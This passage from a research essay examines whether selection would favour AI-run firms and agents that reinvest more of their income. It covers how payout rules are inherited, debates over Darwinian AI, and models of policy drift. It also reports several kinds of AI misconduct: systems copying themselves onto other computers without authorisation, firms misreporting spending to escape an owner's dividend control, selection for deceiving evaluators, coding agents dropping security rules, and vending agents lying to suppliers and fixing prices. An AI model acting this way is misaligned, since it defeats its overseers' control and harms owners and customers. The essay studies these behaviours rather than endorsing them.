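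It is less clear whether AI managers would build empires. An AI manager presumably wouldn't want the perks of running a larger firm. But one that was told to maximise growth, or trained on measures of growth, might fund poor projects as readily as a human who wanted those perks. Replacing a human manager with an AI doesn't solve the underlying problem, which is that whoever chooses the investments doesn't bear the cost of bad ones.

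Other weaknesses in the link between reinvestment and growth depend little on who runs the firm. A product can saturate its market. Chips, land and electricity can run short, and a firm's own expansion can change the prices that made it profitable, as in Blume and Easley's cycles. Returns will also differ as long as some firms have better models, better data or better access to private deals, even if AI evens out the quality of investment advice as Trammell and Patel expect. Dutta and Radner's theorem might not apply in some places, because a firm whose extra capital kept earning more than the market rate would have no reason to set a threshold. Elsewhere, copying might stop the theorem from applying, since Dutta and Radner find that selection favours profit maximisers if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. That is far-fetched for a steel mill and somewhat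 less so for a firm made largely of software.

The effect of reinvestment on growth also depends on whether the firm has to reinvest in itself. A manufacturer that keeps 90% of its income and spends it all on more factories will eventually build some that earn poor returns. An AI agent that manages a pool of money can instead buy a broad mix of other firms' shares, so its last dollar earns about what the market earns. For this agent, r falls much less as s rises, and the discouraging evidence on retained earnings mostly doesn't apply. The studies of dividends are a better guide to AI-run firms that stick to one line of business.

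Outside finance will probably keep weakening the link between reinvestment and growth as long as investors, human or otherwise, have savings to place. OpenAI's growth in 2026 depended far more on its valuation than on any profit it kept. An AI agent that could not sell shares in itself or take out a loan would have to grow out of its own income, much like the capitalists in Blume and Easley's model who can invest only in their own firms. The fraction of income it kept would then matter much more than it does for OpenAI.

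## What AI firms and agents inherit, and who does the selecting

A rule, habit or instruction sets the fraction of income that an AI firm or agent keeps. Selection on reinvestment builds up over the years only if that rule keeps governing the money as it grows. An animal can hardly be separated from its genes, but an AI firm's money can be separated from its rule, because the rule is usually text or software and the money sits in an account.

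### What carries a reinvestment policy

The model itself is the most obvious candidate for what AI firms and agents inherit. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how it responds to any input. They are stored in a file, so people can copy them almost perfectly. Cells copy DNA less accurately. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* gives an error rate of about one letter in 100,000 before the cell's repair machinery corrects most of the errors.

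Even so, model weights are a poor way to pass on a payout policy, because the same model can work for a pension fund that pays out everything and a start-up that pays out nothing. The developer also usually keeps the weights and rents out access. A customer whose business grows a hundredfold may run a hundred times as many copies of the model, but it can switch to a competitor's model next year and keep all its money. If a model has a general leaning, such as a reluctance to spend, all its customers share it, so selection can act on that leaning only if rival models lean differently.

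The system prompt, the text an operator gives a model before it starts work, can hold an exact rule such as "reinvest 90% of income". Copying the prompt is as exact as copying weights, but the rule may be lost if a model rewrites the prompt for each new agent. If each rewrite kept the rule 95% of the time, fewer than half of the prompts would still contain it after fourteen successive rewrites. The operator can also replace a prompt in a minute without touching the agent's account.

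Many agents also keep a memory, which consists of notes that they save and read later. A copy of an agent can start with all of these notes, whereas a child doesn't inherit the skills its parents learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses "Lamarckian evolution" for the inheritance of learned improvements by later models or agents, and "Darwinian" for selection among existing variants. An agent that has learned from experience to keep a larger reserve could pass that lesson directly to its copies.

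A company's charter stays with the capital more firmly, because it binds the company that owns the capital, whoever manages it. A parent company can reuse its charter word for word when it sets up a subsidiary. Most charters leave dividends to the board, but the law sometimes limits the board's choice. An American real estate investment trust must pay out at least 90% of its taxable income to keep its tax status, so its legal form keeps its reinvestment rate low. Founders could fix a high rate almost as firmly by banning dividends in an AI firm's charter, until the shareholders voted to amend it.

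In most firms the owner's instructions override everything else. An owner of ten firms can send the same order to all ten, but the order is tied to the owner, not to the firms. When the owner sells a firm, the buyer's instructions govern its capital, and when the owner buys one, the owner's existing instructions extend to its capital. The unit that persists in this case is the owner's whole portfolio.

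Someone who acquires money does not inherit the last holder's way of using it, but someone who acquires a machine might. If a robot factory's software puts 90% of the factory's output into building more robot factories, it will keep doing so after a sale unless the buyer replaces the software.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list similar carriers: prompts, memories, adapters (small files that modify a model's behaviour), tools, code and policies. They want developers of high-impact agent systems to keep lineage records for them, and regulators to ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" Their proposed assessment covers whether a system can create new instances, whether its traits persist in them, what makes the traits vary, what selects among them, and what access the system has to the outside world. It omits whether the agent keeps what it earns,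 which matters most for selection on reinvestment because an agent with no money of its own accumulates nothing, even if its copies are perfect.

### Routines and the firms that hold them

Economists distinguished a strategy from its holder long before AI agents existed. In their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared a firm's routines, which resemble the rules in Winter's 1964 model, to genes. Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen later called the firm an interactor, philosopher David Hull's term for something that meets its environment as a whole, so that its success or failure determines which genes or routines spread. A finch is an interactor, and so is a firm, because it expands or goes bankrupt with all its routines at once.

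A firm can grow far more than an organism can. If it grows a hundredfold, its payout rule governs a hundred times as much capital, although nobody has copied the rule. Boudry and Friederich count growth without clear acts of reproduction, as in empires, among the marginal cases of Darwinian evolution. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* reports simulations in which natural selection works on populations whose members never reproduce, so long as their interactions with the environment change the mix of variants over time. The paper is concerned with the origin of life, but its description also fits firms well. A strategy inside a growing firm has to persist, and faithful copying becomes important only when the firm sets up subsidiaries, launches new agents or replaces its model.

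AI agents may combine both routes. Vallier (2025) uses the term "strategic replicators" for agents that both choose strategies and control their own replication. Vallier notes that John von Neumann founded game theory, which covers the first ability, and the theory of self-reproducing machines, which covers the second, but that nobody merged them. An AI agent that decides what fraction of its income to spend on further copies of itself would be a strategic replicator, and that fraction is its reinvestment rate.

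### Who sets the payout in 2026

Most AI agents that earn money in late 2026 earn it for whoever deployed them. A company rents a model, tells it what to do and keeps the revenue, and the company's board and shareholders decide on dividends. Boards and shareholders also decide on dividends at the AI developers.

The public examples closest to an independent AI business are small. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and lost money. Any profit would have belonged to the people who set up the shop, and they could close it at any time. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a following on social media. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, looked after the money.

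So people currently set the payout in nearly every case, and they have the legal right to. Whether selection can still act under those conditions depends partly on what kind of evolution AI systems undergo, which philosophers and biologists dispute.

### The dispute over Darwinian AI

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI systems already meet Lewontin's three conditions. There are many systems, they differ in how well they perform, and developers keep and copy features of the ones that perform best. Hendrycks expected competition between companies and between countries to produce AIs that deceive, seek power and gather resources, because natural selection usually produces selfish creatures.

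Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They draw on Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, including how faithful the copying is, whether success depends on an individual's own traits or on luck, and whether small changes have small effects. AI development scores low on several of these because engineers borrow freely from one another and make large changes on purpose. They put most weight on who does the selecting. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, and breeders have made many of them meek and obedient, because a dog that bites people rarely gets to breed. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop, release and copy, so AI is domesticated by the usual test in biology, which is control over reproduction.

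They don't equate this with safety, since people breed fighting dogs too. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become dangerous in just the way he describes if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money.

The owner of an AI firm acts as its breeder, and many owners want dividends. If owners keep complete control, they decide what each firm does, but selection can still act between owners. For example, suppose two herders have full control of their flocks and start with a hundred sheep each. Both flocks produce twenty lambs a year for every hundred sheep. One herder keeps 90% of the lambs and eats the rest, while the other keeps only 40%. Ignoring deaths, after twenty years the first has about 2,740 sheep and the second about 470, so the herder who keeps more lambs owns 85% of all the sheep.

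Boudry and Friederich point out that competition has often made technologies safer. Airlines, for example, compete partly on their safety records, and regulators punish lapses. The same argument doesn't apply to reinvestment, because passengers care about crashes but have no reason to care how much profit an airline retains. Shareholders do care, and they select firms according to differing preferences.

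### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in PNAS about "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components and learning rules can themselves evolve. Its abstract, which The Living Library reprinted, contrasts breeder scenarios, where people decide which systems reproduce and by what standard, with ecosystem scenarios, where the environment selects and people gradually lose control. Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, is an example of an ecosystem scenario. Parasites evolved among its programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, is closer to breeding. Boudry observes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the coding tests that determine which of the machine's agents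 have descendants.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the domestication of animals should not reassure us that we can control AI. Farmers bred cattle for milk and meat, which have little effect on how easily people can control a cow, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which greatly affects how easily people can control it. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, also reports their warning that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for ways around the control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

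A dividend is a control of this kind. Suppose an owner takes half of all reported profit from a group of AI-run firms that earn 20% a year. A firm that reports honestly keeps 10% and grows by 10%. Another firm records a tenth of its income as maintenance but spends it on expansion, so it reports 18%, pays 9% and grows by 11%. After thirty years it is 31% larger than the honest firm. No AI needs to have planned this, because a few firms might classify spending differently. An owner who looks only at total profit would see nothing wrong.

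Critics of the domestication analogy also argue that AI has many selectors, including hobbyists, platforms and criminals, which makes it more like an ecology than a farm. Boudry replies that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of breeders, and that breeders with different tastes pull in different directions, making it less likely that every AI ends up selfish. This is a reasonable point about selfishness, but diversity among owners helps selection act on reinvestment, because their different payout policies supply the variation that selection needs. Capital then drifts toward the owners who take out least.

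In July 2026, after PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's criticism, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They cited reports that AI systems had replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and had made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledged that evolution had not produced these abilities, but argued that they make an ecosystem scenario possible, and that regulators shouldn't wait for certainty when the stakes are this high.

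In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders have always judged animals by outward traits, without knowing any genetics. His main objection is that "goal" can mean either the fixed drives of evolved creatures, which are tied to their own survival, or the narrow targets of programmed systems. He says an AI with no request to answer will sit idle indefinitely. He endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but expects that well-behaved AIs would help hunt down any that got loose.

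The two sides disagree less about reinvestment than they seem to. Paying dividends is among the easiest traits for a breeder to observe, which favours Boudry. But money compounds in a savings account without any drives, so selection can act on reinvestment even if Boudry is right about what AI wants.

### Twenty agents in a market

Almost all of this debate has gone on without experiments. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment on populations of twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as finding the difference between two products of five-digit numbers. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong.

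One market fined an agent 500 for a wrong answer. Another ignored mistakes but charged one unit for each token (a fragment of text) the agent wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left. To replace it, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and the same model rewrote that survivor's prompt with some variation. A third, neutral condition had no money. Each round, the experimenters replaced two randomly chosen agents with rewritten copies of others, also chosen at random. The agents knew nothing about the payment rules or bankruptcy, got no feedback and had no memory between rounds. The experimenters ran each condition ten times.

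| Average over ten runs | Fines for wrong answers | Charge per token | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first round to last | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first round to last | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share of the final agents | 47% | 93% | 32% |

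In eight of the ten runs with a charge per token, every agent at the end descended from the prompt of just one of the original twenty agents. This never happened in the neutral runs, although agents were replaced at almost the same pace, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The collapse in accuracy is the most striking result, because nothing in the token market penalized accuracy directly. Agents that showed their working used more tokens and got more answers right, and the correlation between token use and accuracy across all 1,751 agents was 0.82. A charge on tokens therefore removed the careful agents. Late prompts in that market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Selection on reinvestment could have a similar side effect. If AI firms that retain more income crowd out the rest, the survivors may also spend little on safety or customer service, even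 though nothing directly rewards that neglect.

In the neutral runs, which had no selection, accuracy still rose by 29 points, apparently because the model tended to make prompts more elaborate whenever it rewrote them. That rise was not statistically significant, but it is about half the size of the 57-point rise in the market that fined mistakes. Perhaps half of the improvement in that market therefore came from changes made during copying, which the Price equation calls the transmission term. If a model that rewrote prompts for AI firms had a similar bias toward caution or growth, average reinvestment rates would change even if every firm grew at the same speed.

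The experiment doesn't test selection on reinvestment. Only the prompt passes from parent to offspring, and every new agent starts with 1,000 units regardless of its parent's balance. A profitable agent is more likely to survive and can become a parent, but it can't use its profit to buy a second agent or a larger share of the work. Agents also don't choose how much to keep or pay out. At 160 tokens an answer, the average agent in the token market was still losing 60 units a round at the end, so the market kept going only because the experimenters gave each replacement a fresh balance. Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately left out trade and communication between agents, and used one model and one kind of task.

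A test of reinvestment could start from the same design. Each prompt would include a rule for splitting income between an owner and the agent's own balance, and an agent with 2,000 units could give half of them to a new agent along with a copy of its prompt. The experimenters could then measure whether agents that pay their owners less take over, and how fast rewriting erodes their rule.

### Machines that build machines

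Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, analyse a theoretical economy in which a reinvestment policy can't be separated from the capital it governs. The machines can make both consumer goods and more machines, and each wears out after one round of production. Each machine's software has a single setting, h, the number of new machines it builds before it turns to consumer goods. Every new machine receives an exact copy of the software. People still control the fixed supply of electricity, and they buy and sell the machines.

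The best setting for people is h = 1. Each machine then replaces itself and makes consumer goods with the rest of its output. Suppose a small software error produces some machines with h above 1. If buyers can read the software, prices can keep these machines from spreading, because when they are worth nothing, the firms that own them have no reason to supply enough electricity for them to multiply. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the faulty ones get as much electricity as the others and spread.

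Ely and Szentes's main result concerns the case in between, where buyers see an imperfect measurement of how many machines a given machine has built. Take the harshest possible response, in which buyers scrap all the offspring of any machine whose reading is higher than a normal machine could ever produce. If G is the cumulative distribution of the measurement error and a is the largest possible error, the faulty type multiplies each round by

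h × G(1 + a − h)

Suppose errors never exceed 0.1 and follow a triangular distribution, so large errors are rare. A machine that builds 5% too many copies loses its offspring 12.5% of the time, and its type shrinks by about 8% a round. But a machine that builds only 1% too many loses them 0.5% of the time, and its type grows by about 0.5% a round. Small enough deviations always spread, because as the excess shrinks, the chance of detection falls faster than the advantage. Ely and Szentes prove that with any imperfection, the only stable equilibrium is one in which machines build only machines and people consume nothing.

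The theorem doesn't specify how quickly the faulty type spreads, and the same formula suggests that better measurement would slow it greatly. At 0.5% a round, the faulty type takes about 140 rounds to double its share. If errors are ten times smaller, the fastest growth that the formula guarantees is a hundred times slower, and doubling takes about 14,000 rounds. The result also assumes that a machine's code always goes into whatever it builds. A buyer who could wipe the hardware and install trusted software would break the link between policy and capital, and the faulty type would lose its advantage. This seems feasible for software on general-purpose chips, and owners who want dividends have good reason to insist on it.

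### AIs that design their successors

Copying may matter less if AI systems design new systems instead of duplicating themselves. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this with an endlessly branching tree of possible programs. Each program designs successors, with probabilities that depend on the program itself. People decide how much computing power each program's successors get, and this allocation is the program's fitness. This is therefore a breeder scenario in which people allocate computing power but don't control how successors are designed.

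In the long run, success in this model depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, which is the geometric mean, over all generations, of the average fitness of a program's descendants in each generation. A program that does well itself but designs poor successors has a low exponent. For example, suppose two AI firms start with the same capital and earn a 20% return with no depreciation. The first reinvests 90% of its income for one year, then hands over to successors that reinvest 50%. The second firm and all its successors reinvest 70%. After ten years the second lineage has a third more capital, even though it grew more slowly in the first year.

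Fitness can fall over time, even to zero, if each program designs a slightly worse one and there are no other branches. Harris proves that fitness will concentrate at the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy that keeps reproducing itself unchanged. For an AI firm, a locked copy might be a successor that inherits the payout rule and a ban on changing it.

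Harris reviews a result from biology that also bears on how strict a payout rule should be. When copying is unreliable, a population on a low, broad fitness peak can beat one on a high, narrow peak, because most offspring of the population on the narrow peak fall off it. In the simplest version of the formula, if copying errors are as wide as the narrow peak, long-run growth is 62% of that peak's height. A peak that is a quarter lower but about three times as wide gives 64% of the same height. A crude rule such as "keep three quarters of income" may therefore outlast a finely tuned one that earns more but stops working after one careless rewrite.

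Harris also shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness on top of its real ability, evolution selects for both ability and deception. Harris suggests allocating resources by purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task, instead of human judgment. Cash the owner has received is more objective in this sense than the profit an AI firm reports, but an owner who rewarded only that cash would select against reinvestment.

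All of this assumes that people allocate the computing power. A firm that pays for its successors' computing out of retained income does not need anyone to allocate it to them. The owner could still shut the firm down, but otherwise the size of the next generation would depend on how much the firm earned and how much of that it kept.

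## Goal drift and changes of strategy

In the example of the three slipping firms, every firm's reinvestment rate fell by the same amount each year, so the same firm still ended up with most of the capital. Real policies change unevenly. One board starts paying dividends while its rivals keep reinvesting, or one agent loses its instructions while the others keep theirs. Each such change moves capital from the high reinvestors to the low ones. If this happens often enough, the high reinvestors never come to own much.

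### How much drift selection can withstand

Suppose all firms earn the same return r, and each has either a high reinvestment rate or a low one, with a gap of Δs between the two. The high reinvestors hold a share x of all capital. Their capital grows faster than the low reinvestors' by r·Δs a year, which on its own would push x toward 100%. Now suppose that each year a fraction m of the high reinvestors' capital comes under a low-reinvestment policy, and that nothing moves the other way. Then

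dx/dt = x(1 − x)·r·Δs − m·x

The share stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at

x = 1 − m/(r·Δs)

If m is at least r·Δs, the high reinvestors die out, however much capital they start with. This is because their growth advantage over the average firm is (1 − x)·r·Δs, which is largest when they are rare and never exceeds r·Δs.

If the return on capital is 10%, the capital of firms that reinvest 90% of their income grows 2 percentage points a year faster than that of firms that reinvest 70%. If 1% of the high reinvestors' capital switches to the lower rate each year, their share of all capital settles at half. If 2% switches, their share falls to zero. At a return of 100%, which a fully automated economy might offer, they would keep 90% of all capital even with 2% switching each year.

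| High reinvestors' capital that switches each year | Their eventual share of all capital, return of 10% | Eventual share, return of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 75% | 97.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 95% |
| 2% | 0% | 90% |
| 10% | 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% |

The cutoff is less sharp if some capital also switches from low to high reinvestment. With a 10% return, if 2% of the high group's capital switches to low each year and 0.5% of the low group's switches to high, high reinvestors keep 39% of all capital. Without selection, the same flows would leave them with 20%.

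A higher return reduces the effect of drift, as the table suggests, only if drift does not speed up as much as growth does. Heirs inherit about once every thirty years whatever the interest rate, so their changes of mind matter less when growth is faster. In an AI firm, drift may instead build up with each decision or model update. An agent that serves ten times as many customers has to decide on ten times as many requests for a discount, and if AI research raised returns, new models probably arrive faster too.

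Suppose each update turns one in fifty high reinvestors into a low one. With two updates a year, m is about 4%, twice the most that selection can offset at a 10% return. If the return rises to 100% and updates come ten times as often, m is about 40%, again twice the limit.

Higher returns raise the annual limit on switching, but the limit per doubling of capital stays about the same. At a 10% return, a firm that reinvests 90% doubles its capital in 7.7 years, and the limit of 2% a year allows about 14% of the group's capital to switch in that time. At a 100% return, capital doubles in nine months and the limit is 20% a year, so about 14% can still switch per doubling.

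### How long people keep a policy

Firms run by people don't seem to set a high standard for keeping to one reinvestment strategy. In a 2006 study of listed American industrial companies, Harry DeAngelo, Linda DeAngelo and René Stulz found that a high fraction paid dividends when their equity consisted largely of past profits, and almost none did when it consisted mostly of money that shareholders had put in. This fits a life cycle in which young companies have more good projects than cash, and begin paying dividends as they mature and have more cash than they can invest well.

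This pattern works against selection, because a firm that reinvests its profits builds up the kind of equity that goes with paying dividends. Firms also tend to start paying dividends once they are large, so the change moves a lot of capital at once. Few switch back, since companies are reluctant to cut a dividend. A company that begins paying dividends may still reinvest most of its income, so the finding indicates the direction of the change better than its size. If firms remained heavy reinvestors for 25 years on average, m would be 4%. At a 10% return, the group of heavy reinvestors would then survive only because new firms kept joining it.

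Research on corporate debt gives some idea of how long financial habits last. Michael Lemmon, Michael Roberts and Jaime Zender reported in 2008 that companies with a lot of debt tended to remain heavily indebted for more than two decades, and companies with little debt tended to keep it low. They traced most of the variation in debt ratios to something about each company that stayed constant. Harry DeAngelo and Richard Roll disagreed in 2015. They compared the same companies many years apart and found that the ranking by debt became less similar as the gap lengthened, and that stable debt ratios were uncommon and almost always temporary.

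Part of the disagreement is about whether to track groups of companies or individual ones. Groups can keep different averages for twenty years while their members move a good deal within and between them. Selection on the whole population can work with lasting differences between groups, but an owner who wants one particular firm to compound for a century needs that firm to keep its position. Neither study measured reinvestment, so we don't know how often human firms switch reinvestment strategies.

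Families have a similar problem. Trammell and Patel think the growth of family fortunes has been limited partly because heirs periodically splurge them. If a quarter of heirs abandon the family's policy, and each generation lasts thirty years, m is about 1% a year. If half do, it is 2.3%, which is too much for selection at a 10% return. Trammell and Patel add that in an automated economy, heirs would find it almost impossible to recover from a splurge, because they would have no valuable labour to start again with.

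### Drift in a trading game

Researchers call it goal drift when an AI agent strays from its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held, and the two goals called for different shares. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news stories and emails that pushed it toward the other goal without ordering it to change. The drift score is the drop in the fraction of its budget that the agent put into shares that suited its assigned goal, compared with the fraction it put there without this pressure. If that fraction falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

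Agents given a bare statement of the profit goal ended with scores between 0.51 and 0.93, averaged over 20 runs, while those given the emissions goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift nearly vanished when the prompt added that the stated goal was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other.

Goal drift reappeared in a second test, in which the agents had instructions to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain value and then switch to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models, switched almost perfectly even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit, but GPT-4o mini drifted badly after 16. Agents failed more often by keeping shares from the profit phase than by buying more of them.

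Arike and colleagues suspected that the agents were imitating their own past behaviour. There was much less drift when they replaced the profit-chasing phase with meaningless filler of the same length, so the length of the record was not the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agents' replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

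If they are right, some drift would favour reinvestment. Suppose a founder tells an AI manager to keep all profits until the firm is worth a billion dollars and to pay them out after that. A manager that copies its own past behaviour would go on keeping them. In the model above, this capital should have switched from high to low reinvestment but did not, which lowers m.

Newer models drift much less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) reran the pressure test with a clear prompt on models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found no drift over 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations, in any model newer than GPT-4o mini.

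That is encouraging, but it doesn't settle whether the rate is below the threshold. Each model's ten runs of 30 quarters add up to 75 simulated years. By the usual rule of thumb, seeing no cases in that time rules out, with 95% confidence, only true rates above about 4% a year, and selection at a 10% return needs a rate below 2%. The emails were far more insistent than most real ones, which makes the test harder than real conditions, but a simulated quarter involves only a handful of decisions, which makes it easier.

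Menon and colleagues then let the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal. Several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal in the prompt, and some others recognised the right goal but did not fully pursue it. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to sort a queue of patients, most models recovered easily, so the effect depends a good deal on the setting.

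Training can pull an agent away from its instructions too. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and then twelve programming tasks, with comments in the code that encouraged breaking the rule. When the rule was to skip a security check to save time, GPT-5 mini obeyed at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, the model mostly obeyed. Nobody has tested a payout rule like this. A model trained to be helpful might be easier to persuade to give money away than to keep it. If so, every firm that used the model would drift in the same direction.

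### Where the rule is stored

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around a long-running agent periodically replaces the older part of its history with a short summary. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether standing rules survive this. Each agent received a rule, did a long stretch of routine work and then got a request that the rule forbade. None of the seven models broke a rule while the full history was in view. After a single summary, they broke rules 30% of the time on average, ranging from 0% for one model to 59% for two. For a rule against purchases above $100, the rate rose by 43 percentage points. Agents whose summary still contained the rule always obeyed it.

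If every summary did as much damage to the spending rule as the first, about 6% of agents would still obey it after five summaries. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, and longer ones did less harm. Still, a busy agent's history might need summarising many times a year, and no plausible return on capital could make up for so many agents ceasing to follow the rule.

When Chen put the same kind of rule in the system message, which the software never summarises, summaries caused no violations. Repeating the rule after every summary also worked and added about 47 tokens. So an AI firm's drift could be far above or far below the threshold, depending on whether its engineers spend a few minutes making sure its rules stay in place after each summary.

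### Agents that run shops

The longest tests of AI agents in business involve vending machines. In the first, *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, an agent had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee in a simulation. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistakenly thought a delivery had arrived, failed to restock the machine, wrote to nonexistent executives and declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it complained of unauthorised charges. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, notes that capable models made money in most runs, but that every model had some runs that collapsed in this way and rarely recovered. The collapses had no clear connection to the agent's memory filling up.

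A collapse is different from a change of policy, since the firm doesn't start paying dividends and may simply fail. But it also removes capital from the firm's group, so for this purpose it counts toward m.

In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had milder problems running a real shop in the company's office. It offered employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

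The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, with better tools and a second agent as chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper. The shop was mostly profitable by December 2025. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspected that the shop made money despite the chief executive, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared its weaknesses. Requiring the shopkeeper to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more than adding the chief executive. Customers who tried to exploit the agents still could. At the Wall Street Journal, according to Futurism, an agent with $1,000 to spend went bankrupt after purchases that included a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

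The simulations have since become harder and the models better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a simulated year, with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had set a record average balance of $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000. In October, *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave single agents a network of 20 simulated machines for 180 days. Four of the five models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, finished behind a simple program that managed the stock by fixed rules. The agents had trouble turning what they learned into better policies.

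None of these tests includes an owner who takes dividends. The simulated agent keeps whatever it earns and is scored on what it has at the end. The tests are therefore evidence about competence and steadiness, but only indirect evidence about whether an agent would stick to a payout rule for decades. The success of the simple program suggests that a firm could avoid this uncertainty by using a short conventional program to divide the profit and letting an AI run everything else.

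### New models every few months

Even an agent that never drifts will soon be replaced by a newer model. Between 28 May and 3 August 2026, Andon Labs and the press reported vending results for three successive Claude models, which behaved quite differently from one another. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that was less deceptive than its predecessors and made less money. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that the next model had partly returned to the earlier behavior. In business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two identical models would differ by that much about one time in ten, but the change fits Andon Labs' other observations, such as lying to suppliers.

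These changes came with the model upgrade, and nobody running a vending business chose them. A firm's attitude to reinvestment could change the same way if it depends on the model's judgment. Suppose a firm changes models three times a year. At a 10% return and a gap of 0.2 between reinvestment rates, selection can withstand a switching rate of 2% a year, so each model change must have less than a 0.7% chance of turning a high reinvestor into a low one. At a 100% return, the limit rises to about 7% per model change, provided that firms don't also change models more often.

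Many firms use the same few models, so their strategies will often change together. If an upgrade made every customer of one developer reinvest five points less, those customers would keep their positions relative to one another but lose ground to firms that used other models. If all the developers' models changed in the same way at once, every firm would reinvest less, like the three firms in the earlier example, and the drop might be larger than selection could reverse in a decade.

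Replacing the model doesn't remove old drift either, as the funds that drifted under GPT-4o mini show. A firm normally gives its new model the last one's records and notes. In an experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026), an agent built up 50 items of memory under an edited description of itself. After the original description was restored, the agent's answers were still nearly as far from its original ones as before. The measure picks up changes in wording as well as conduct, so this is only weak evidence that old memories preserve a new policy. Clearing the memory as well restored the original input exactly, which no company can do with a human manager.

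### Commitment technology

The main argument that AI could keep to a policy better than people can is that a firm can copy its instructions exactly, keep them in a message that the software never summarises, return an agent to an earlier state and leave the payout to a fixed program. Trammell and Patel expect people to invest more in "commitment technology" as the economy automates. The term covers anything that stops owners or their heirs from changing their minds, including family trusts that pass on wealth without the right to spend it quickly.

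Few owners have an obvious reason to want this. Someone who hopes to live off a firm's profits needs to keep the right to take them. An owner who cares only about growth would do better to bind a whole portfolio than a single firm, because a single firm may run out of good projects. The owners most likely to want it are charities meant to last and people who care about their family's relative position a century from now.

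Selection could make a few such owners important. In the earlier case, high reinvestors lose 1% of their capital to switching each year and have settled at half of the total. To keep that share, they must outgrow the average by 1% a year before switching losses. A high reinvestor that can't switch avoids those losses, so its share rises by 1% a year and doubles in about 70 years. Firms like it eventually own everything. The advantage of commitment equals the drift it prevents, so it is small if AI firms hardly drift anyway.

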